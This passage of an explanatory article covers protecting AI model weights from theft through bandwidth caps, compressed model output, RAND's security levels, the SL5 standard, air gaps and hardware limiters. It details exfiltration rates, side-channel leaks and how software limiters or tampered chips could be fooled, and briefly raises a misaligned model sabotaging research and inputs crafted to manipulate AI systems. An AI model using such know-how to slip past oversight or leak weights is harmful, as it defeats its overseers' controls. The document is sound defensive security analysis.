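
The most extreme method sends only ten bits from the strong model, Opus. Claude Haiku, the smallest of the Claude 4.5 models, runs outside the capped data centre, attempts the problem and writes ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. A second copy of Haiku inside does exactly the same work, so it produces the same questions and they don't need to be sent. Opus answers them, the answers leave the data centre as one bit each, and the outer Haiku uses them to revise its solution. An average Opus answer to a competition maths problem takes about 18,000 bits, so ten bits is about 0.0006 of the original size.

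Rinberg and colleagues took the problems that Haiku had got wrong and Opus had got right, and measured what share Haiku got right after the ten questions. The share was 23% to 72% on the easier tests and 7% to 38% on the harder ones, which are the last three rows of the table. As a control, they had Haiku answer its own questions, which doesn't involve Opus and sends no bits out.

| Test | Problems | Opus answers the questions | Haiku answers the questions |
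|---|---|---|---|
| School maths | 110 | 23.3% | 19.1% |
| Algebra | 85 | 27.5% | 28.6% |
| Geometry | 51 | 37.3% | 28.1% |
| Number theory | 12 | 72.2% | 66.7% |
| Science, multiple choice | 15 | 40.0% | 40.0% |
| Competition maths | 34 | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| Python programming | 44 | 37.9% | 36.4% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 206 | 7.9% | 6.5% |

Across all eight tests, Haiku solved about 118 of the 557 problems with Opus's answers and about 107 with its own. Most of the improvement therefore came from giving Haiku a second, more structured attempt. The 72% is based on only 12 problems. The science results are not very informative, because all three Claude models in the study scored between 28% and 34% on that test, barely above guessing. Current models score over 90%, so the study's set-up probably caused the low scores.

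One of the paper's examples supports the same conclusion. A shopper buys $5 of food and $10 of other goods, with a 10% tax on the other goods. Haiku's first total was wrong. Its ninth question was whether the correct total was $5 + $11 = $16. Opus answered no, although $16 is right, and Haiku then gave $16 anyway. Rinberg and colleagues say the "no" exposed an arithmetic error, but Haiku had evidently found the right total by the time it wrote the question. They report in their post that Opus answered yes to every question in 31% of the successful cases.

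Opus may also have had help that it would not have in a real service. According to the paper's main text, Opus saw the correct answer to each problem when it replied, but an appendix describes the main results as based on Opus's own solutions. In a separate test that clearly withheld the correct answers, the average success rate was 22.0% with Opus's replies and 21.9% for the control. With the correct answers, the averages were 26.6% for Opus and 23.9% for the control. The separate test also added a judge that could end the questioning early, so the drop may have more than one cause.

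Asking ten times as many questions brought only small and inconsistent gains, but asking better questions helped more. When Opus both wrote and answered the questions, the success rate rose to 51.5% on programming and 13.1% on Humanity's Last Exam. An owner couldn't use that version, because Opus's questions would have to leave the data centre and would take up far more than ten bits. But the result suggests that a small model that was better at asking questions would gain more. *Learning to Ask* (2026) describes training a small model to write questions that a strong model can answer within a fixed number of tokens. Narrowing the question was not enough, because even a precise request could bring a long reply.

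All eight tests have answers that a program can check. Rinberg and colleagues did not include open-ended work such as stories, summaries or advice, where a question like "Is this step correct?" often has no clear answer.

The method is not ready for production, according to the study. When it fails, the owner can send the whole answer with arithmetic coding instead. The inner servers can tell when this is necessary by running the small model and seeing what it concludes. But these whole answers then make up most of the traffic. The post's example is a 1 TB model whose owner sends out 1 TB of text a day, so a thief needs one day without compression. If ten questions were always enough, the theft would take 250 days. If one answer in five still had to be sent whole, compressed to 0.09 of its size, it would take 47 days.

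### Keeping both ends identical

Arithmetic coding works only if the two copies of the small model produce the same probabilities. Rounding differences between machines, which also complicate the check for hidden data, can break this match. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (Adler and Tang, 2026) explains that even a slight mismatch can make the receiver decode a wrong token, which changes the context for every later token and corrupts the rest of the message. Much earlier research missed this because it compressed and decompressed on the same machine. UW SyFI Lab's *Meet LLMc* (2025), about a working compressor of this type, says the team first needed a way to make the model's calculations repeatable.

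The owner has to do this only for the small model, which is much easier than doing it for the whole service. Where exact agreement is impossible, Adler and Tang add a few extra bits that let both ends agree on one set of probabilities, if the mismatch is small. Rinberg and colleagues suggest restarting the code about every 64 tokens, so that an error spoils one block rather than the whole answer. They do not consider this a robust solution yet.

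With the ten questions, a mismatch could mean that Opus answers a different question from the one the outer Haiku asked. A simple fix is for the outer Haiku to send its questions in, since the cap doesn't limit incoming data. Another option is to compress the whole exchange and send it out. Rinberg and colleagues measured this on 90 exchanges and found that each took about 90 bytes. They describe the overhead as modest, but 90 bytes is 720 bits rather than ten. At 1.4 bits per token, a complete 500-token answer would take about as much, 700 bits.

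### Layers of models

The post also proposes extending the arrangement to several layers. The strongest model sits in the centre behind the tightest limit, the next strongest sits in the layer around it behind a looser one, and the pattern continues out to a weak model that serves customers. The innermost limit can be the tightest because the model just outside it is the best available predictor of what the strongest model writes. The weaker models further out need more bits for the same text. A thief who wants the strongest model has to get its weights through every limit, so the innermost one determines how fast they can be stolen.

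An owner could in theory build this design today with exact compression. With brief rewrites or yes-or-no questions, a weaker model might simplify or misread what it receives, and the researchers consider undetected errors unacceptable in most sensitive uses. They also note that the design assumes stronger models are more dangerous to lose. If every model above a certain level were equally dangerous, a thief could steal one from an outer layer, where the limit is looser.

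### Images, sound and video

The study has no data on media other than text, and its methods work by predicting text. The better an owner compresses text, the larger the share of its traffic that other media take up. At 1.4 bits per token, a 100 KB image uses as much of the cap as more than 500 answers of 1,000 tokens each. An owner who has lowered the cap to fit compressed text can't send images out through the same connection.

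Brown and colleagues suggested running the image, speech and video models outside the capped data centre. The language model would then need to send out only a written description or script, which compresses like other text. This would be harder to do with a model that produces speech directly, because a script loses the tone of voice.

### Long agent tasks

Agents write code and commands that must arrive exactly as written, so shortening the text is of little use for much of their output. Lossless compression still applies, and it worked well on conversations about code. A cap on outgoing data is also more practical if most of the traffic is incoming. The post's author estimated from about 20 colleagues' use of AI, including coding agents, that they received about 5 GB of output a week and sent in roughly 20 times as much.

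An agent could also run on a small model outside the data centre and consult the strong one only occasionally. Anthropic sells a tool that works this way, though it is meant to cut costs, not to protect weights. *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku scored 41.2% on BrowseComp, a web research test, when it could ask Opus for advice, compared with 19.7% alone. Even with advice, it scored well below Sonnet, the middle-sized Claude model, working alone. The tool's documentation, *Advisor tool*, recommends the arrangement for long tasks in which most steps are routine, and notes that the benefit shrinks as the small model's ability approaches the advisor's.

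Only the strong model's advice has to leave the data centre, typically 400 to 700 tokens each time. At 1.4 bits per token, the advice takes up at most about 1,000 bits, which is far more than ten bits but still tiny. A cap of 10 GB a day would allow about 7 million such consultations uncompressed, or about 80 million compressed.

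## The SL5 standard's hardware limit and its relation to an air gap

Even if an owner compresses and checks a model's answers well, someone still has to set the cap and build equipment to enforce it. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) suggests caps for ordinary companies and for those that expect foreign intelligence agencies to target them. The report draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop, and gives example measures for each.

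### RAND's five levels

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Where the weights are | Limit on outgoing data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Mostly ordinary cloud servers | None |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | Servers only, never laptops | None |
| SL3 | Criminal groups, industrial spies, insiders | A few central locations, on dedicated machines | Under 1% of the weights' size a year, for staff who run their own code on the weights |
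| SL4 | Most operations by leading states | Separate set-ups with a few controlled connections | About 5% of the weights' size a year over all connections, enforced by hardware |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or special tamper-proof devices | 50 GB a month in any form, for the isolated network |

The SL3 limit is one of three options. Staff can instead use approved programs that return only harmless results, such as the model's text, or work freely on a computer with no network connection, in a room that nobody may bring a storage device into or out of. An SL3 company can therefore serve customers without a cap.

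At SL4 the limit covers everything that leaves, including answers to customers. For the hypothetical 2 TB model, 5% a year is 100 GB, or 274 MB a day. That is about 25 kilobits per second, slower than a dial-up modem of the late 1990s. At 1.4 bits per token, it would carry about 1.6 billion tokens a day, which is plenty for a company's own staff or a small group of approved customers. But Gemini 4 Neon produces 625 billion visible tokens a day by the earlier estimate, so even if these were spread over 100 sites, each site would need about four times its limit.

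RAND also advised owners to assume that a thief would compress the weights to 4 bits each and might need only a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model, and then to treat the model as at least ten times smaller than its file. The experiment by Brown and colleagues has since supported a reduction of about that size. A tenfold reduction lowers the hypothetical model's SL4 limit to 10 GB a year, which the illustrative cap lets through in a day.

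RAND's own SL3 example doesn't meet this standard. It suggests a quota of 1 GB a month for each approved researcher and a possible maximum of 50 accounts. Together, those accounts could take out 600 GB a year, or 60% of a 1 TB model, although the limit on total output is supposed to be around 1%. A thief would need to control all 50 accounts to take that much, but the example shows that per-person quotas can easily add up to far more than the limit on total output.

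SL5 requires the strictest isolation but allows more data out than SL4. For the hypothetical model, the allowance is 50 GB a month, six times the SL4 figure. The SL4 limit still applies to any continuous connection, so in practice the larger allowance is for discs and documents that several people have reviewed and approved. Each disc may hold at most a hundredth of the weights. Even so, a copy compressed to 1 bit per parameter would take up 125 GB, or two and a half months' allowance, so RAND's isolated network relies on the reviewers recognising weights in the material they are asked to approve.

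RAND did not expect a company to serve customers from the isolated network. To serve them, it proposed a new kind of hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device like those banks and internet authorities use to hold secret keys. The device would store the weights and run the model, and would have no function for exporting the weights. RAND knew of no working example in 2024 and concluded that SL5 was not yet achievable.

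Some of the experts thought limiting output would be extremely useful and barely affect legitimate use, while others thought it would be ineffective and very harmful to legitimate use. Both views are reasonable if the two groups had different services in mind. A limit of 274 MB a day would be a minor nuisance for a few hundred researchers but would shut down a public chatbot.

### The Weight Enclave

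Thiergart and colleagues turned RAND's highest level into a set of requirements. Their standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart (2025) described in *Security*, a conference talk, as about 40 people from across the industry. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the aim is for American AI companies to be able to switch on SL5 within three to six months of deciding to, not for every company to adopt it now. Buildings and chips take years to plan, so version 0.1 of the standard concentrates on measures with long lead times, to make SL5 possible by 2028 or 2029.

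The standard's outer protected area, the SL5 Network, has no connection to any outside network. Its computers are in windowless, radio-shielded areas built like the rooms where American intelligence agencies handle secret material, and staff may not bring in wireless devices. The SL5 Network contains smaller networks, called Weight Enclaves, that hold the weights and every system that needs direct access to them. The enclaves are used for training, inference, fine-tuning and interpretability research (the study of a model's inner workings). Weaker models and most experiments run in the outer network.

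Thiergart and colleagues call the enclaves "air-gapped", but they use the term loosely, because code goes into an enclave and answers come out through a controlled connection. The actual air gap surrounds the SL5 Network, and the bandwidth cap applies to what passes from an enclave into that network. A remote thief would have to get the weights past the cap and then out of a network with no outside connection. Greenblatt's proposal has only the cap, since his outer data centre serves customers over the internet. The air gap prevents the owner from selling to the public, because nobody outside the SL5 Network can reach the model.

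The standard requires physical hardware to enforce a hard cap on egress bandwidth. It also asks for monitoring, searches for hidden data and analysis of traffic patterns, but the cap has to make theft unacceptably slow even if all of these fail. Anthropic's present controls depend on someone noticing an attempted theft.

This approach works only if the protected models are "substantially larger" than the outputs that must cross the boundary. If they aren't, the standard requires alternative controls but doesn't name any. RAND's tamper-proof device would be an obvious candidate, because its protection doesn't depend on the model's size.

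Thiergart and colleagues do not say over what period to compare the two sizes, or whether the model's size means the stored file or the smallest useful copy. Both choices affect the result. Suppose 1,000 researchers each receive a million tokens a day from the hypothetical model, which is 2 GB a day uncompressed, or 730 GB a year. A year of output is then a little over a third the size of the 2 TB file, but almost six times the size of the 125 GB copy. Compressing the output to 1.4 bits per token reduces the year's total to 64 GB, and the condition looks plausible again, though not by a wide margin.

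### What stays inside

The standard describes two ways to save bandwidth. An owner can put data-heavy work such as fine-tuning inside the enclave, so that its traffic never reaches the boundary. The owner can also shrink the model's output before sending it out, for example by removing the reasoning text, combining the results of many runs, or extracting only the figures needed. In one of the standard's examples, the strong model writes only a high-level plan for an experiment, and weaker models in the outer network carry it out. This resembles arrangements where a small model consults a stronger one, except that here the small model does nearly all the writing.

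This makes research less convenient. Programs that monitor the model's reasoning have to run inside the enclave, where only tested and cryptographically signed code may run and interactive programming is banned. A researcher who notices something odd in the model's behaviour can't open a session to investigate, but has to write an analysis, get it tested and signed, and wait for a short summary to come out. RAND had already noted that many existing debugging and interpretability tools give their users full access to the weights, so companies would have to replace them.

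### Training at more than one site

Each Weight Enclave must be in a single building. A company may have several enclaves in different places, but may not link them directly by network. Any data too large to send under the cap must be moved on encrypted physical media, such as a drive carried by trusted staff.

This is a small burden for moving a finished model. A 2 TB drive can reach another city in a day, while sending the file under the illustrative cap of 10 GB a day would take 200 days. Training is different, because the machines have to keep exchanging corrections to the weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a group of machines training a 671-billion-parameter model exchanges about 1.3 TB at each training step, and that a step takes roughly ten seconds. At the capped rate, one such exchange would take 134 days.

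Some training methods exchange data much less often. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested one called DiLoCo, in which each group of machines trains by itself for 500 steps before the groups combine their results. This cut the traffic between the two machines in their experiment from over 10 TB to about 100 GB. If each step took ten seconds, couriers would have to carry more than a terabyte between the buildings every 83 minutes. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, which analyzes a limiter the company designed, estimates that training through such a limiter would be at least 350 times less efficient, even with methods meant for slow connections.

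A company that follows the standard will therefore have to do each large training run in one building, or find a method that needs far less communication. Thiergart and colleagues list this as a key open question.

Carrying weights on drives also departs from RAND's advice to let only small-capacity media leave the isolated network, except for tamper-proof devices from which the weights cannot be extracted. The standard allows a whole model on an encrypted drive with "appropriate physical safeguards", and requires two people to approve operations on the weights. If the encryption holds, a thief cannot read a stolen drive without the key. But people who routinely move models have a reason to handle complete copies, and their colleagues expect them to.

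### A cap compared with an air gap

The SL5 standard uses both a hardware bandwidth cap and an air gap, but many companies will have to choose between them. The table compares a hard cap of 10 GB a day on an internet-connected service with a full air gap that has no cap inside it.

| | Hard cap | Air gap |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing the weights over the network | Takes at least 12.5 days for the 125 GB copy | Not possible, apart from slow leaks |
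| Stealing a password or a design document over the network | Takes seconds | Not possible, apart from slow leaks |
| An attacker's instructions coming in | Unrestricted | Have to arrive on media or equipment that someone brings in |
| Selling the model to the public | Possible if the answers fit | Not possible |
| Use by the company's own staff | From any office | Only inside the isolated area |
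| Moving weights between machines in the network | Unrestricted behind the cap | Unrestricted |
| Training at several sites | Impractical across the capped link | Possible over private encrypted lines, if the isolated network covers all the sites |

An air gap protects against more kinds of theft than a cap does, particularly theft of small files, but a cap lets the owner keep running the business that pays for the model. A cap does not limit incoming data, so an attacker can send in new instructions as often as they like. An isolated network still needs training data and software updates, and the standard calls for companies to screen all such material for content designed to manipulate AI systems. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

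Data can also leak across an air gap. RAND's list of attack methods cites research in which isolated computers sent out data through their internal speakers or by using their memory chips as radio transmitters. Such side channels are usually slow. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a study from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, considers how countries might inspect each other's data centres. It argues that tolerating a leak of a few kilobits per second makes the defences much cheaper. At 5 kilobits per second, it calculates, a model with 70 billion parameters stored at 8 bits each would take over three years to leak.

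The 125 GB copy of the hypothetical model would take more than six years to send at that speed. For protecting the weights, a realistic air gap with a small leak therefore differs only in degree from a tight cap, and this one is equivalent to a cap of 54 MB a day. That is almost exactly RAND's SL3 limit of 1% a year for a 2 TB model.

### What neither prevents

People can carry data past both the hardware limit and an air gap, and a 125 GB copy fits on a fingernail-sized memory card. Stopping this takes guards, searches and rules about who may be alone with the machines. The standard requires at least two authorised people in the protected areas at all times, and double doors that let people through one at a time. RAND would add armed guards and weekly inspections of the equipment for drill holes, hidden devices and replaced cables.

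Tampered hardware also threatens both an air gap and a bandwidth cap. A hidden radio in a supplier's chip could send data out without a cable, and a hidden fault in the device that enforces the cap could make the cap fail. RAND cites a report that the Stuxnet worm, which sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, got into the programme's facilities through hacked suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues point out that an attacker who can change a chip while it is being made can bypass every other protection. They therefore want manufacturers to build in protection against tampering, and they want AI chips to refuse unsigned code even when an attacker controls the host computer.

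The SL5 standard also requires two encryption devices from different suppliers, in series, on every link between buildings, so that a flaw in one product doesn't expose the data. It doesn't require two bandwidth limiters from different suppliers, though the same reasoning applies, as Greenblatt recognised in his proposal.

An air gap stops small secrets from leaving over the network, but it doesn't stop leaks through conversations, visible screens and people's memories, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn can also expose training methods.

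The hardware limit and an air gap also both leave the model open to misuse in place, though an air gap makes this slower and riskier because someone inside must memorise the model's output or smuggle it out. Neither measure does much to stop a misaligned model from sabotaging the research it has been given.

### Enforcing a rate in hardware

The simplest limiter is a slow cable, which RAND gives as its example for SL4. A cable has no software to attack and no settings to change, but ordinary network equipment may be too fast. The illustrative cap of 10 GB a day is a little under 1 megabit per second, while the slowest common Ethernet runs at 10 megabits per second and would let through 108 GB a day. An owner would need a more unusual link or a device that slows the traffic. For the points where data crosses the boundary, RAND recommends chips that do one simple job and can't run arbitrary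 programs.

The 2026 work by Sarbakysh and Moskvin is useful evidence on the engineering, although their limits are meant to prevent training, not theft. They think a small team could deploy a simple software version in only a few weeks. But it would be trivial to fool, because the monitoring software would run on the machines it monitors. An intruder with full control of the servers could fool a software limit running on them in the same way.

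Their tests also show why a hard limit is easier to rely on than an alarm. The monitor took a reading only every 15 seconds, so it could miss short bursts of traffic, and they found that building a more precise one would be a substantial project. A hard limit restricts the traffic directly, so nobody has to measure it.

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits bandwidth with data processing units, which are network cards with their own processors. The limit therefore does not depend on the main computer's software. But the cards run their own software, which a very capable attacker might change, so they are probably less secure than a slow cable.

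A limit just tight enough to prevent training would be much too loose to protect weights. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's figure of 1 MB per second would allow 86 GB a day, so the 125 GB copy could leave in a day and a half. Their experiment used only four GPUs and small models, so it is weak evidence of how a limiter would perform in a full-size data centre.

Other hardware can enforce the direction of traffic instead of its speed. A data diode lets data through one way only, usually with a light source at one end of an optical fibre and a sensor at the other. Commercial versions exist, such as the optical diode that Defendable Technologies describes in a document for Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. A diode that points inward stops all theft over that connection, but an AI service also has to send answers back, so it needs a second, outward path. A thief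 could send the weights out over that path unless something limits its speed or checks its contents.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) uses such diodes in a complete design for SL5 data centres that run finished models but do not train new ones. The systems inside are divided into strictly separate parts, and the rules for passing data between them are mathematically proved correct. RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was out of reach, but it now says that companies could build these centres with proven technology. The change is smaller than it looks, because the new design avoids the hardest case by fixing the software, limiting connections and allowing few people to enter. RAND recommends the centres for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, not for general use.

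### Doubts about the standard

The standard gives no figure for the bandwidth limit. Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to set its own, based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects, and they list the thresholds among their open questions. A company could follow the wording with a limit based on its 16-bit file. If it chose a rate at which stealing that 2 TB file would take two years, stealing the 125 GB copy would take about a month and a half.

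The standard lets a company's own security officer certify its protected areas, so nobody independent has to check the choice. Thiergart and colleagues question whether this private certification gives meaningful assurance compared with a government inspection. They also don't know whether chips with the required protections will be available in time, or whether an enclave should be a separate rack, room or building.

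The experts RAND interviewed disagreed fundamentally about SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. If the second group is right, a company could give up its public service and still have its model stolen, most likely through a person or a supplier rather than over the network. The cap would still have closed off one route, which is more than most single measures can guarantee, but losing the public service would be a large sacrifice for that protection.

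A planned data centre may help answer some of these questions. MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)*, a recruitment page from a research training programme, says that the task force will build a prototype SL5 data centre with leading AI companies, and it seeks researchers to build and measure the air gap. But the Institute for Security and Technology considers it likely that, on the present path, AI companies will automate AI research before any of them reaches SL5.
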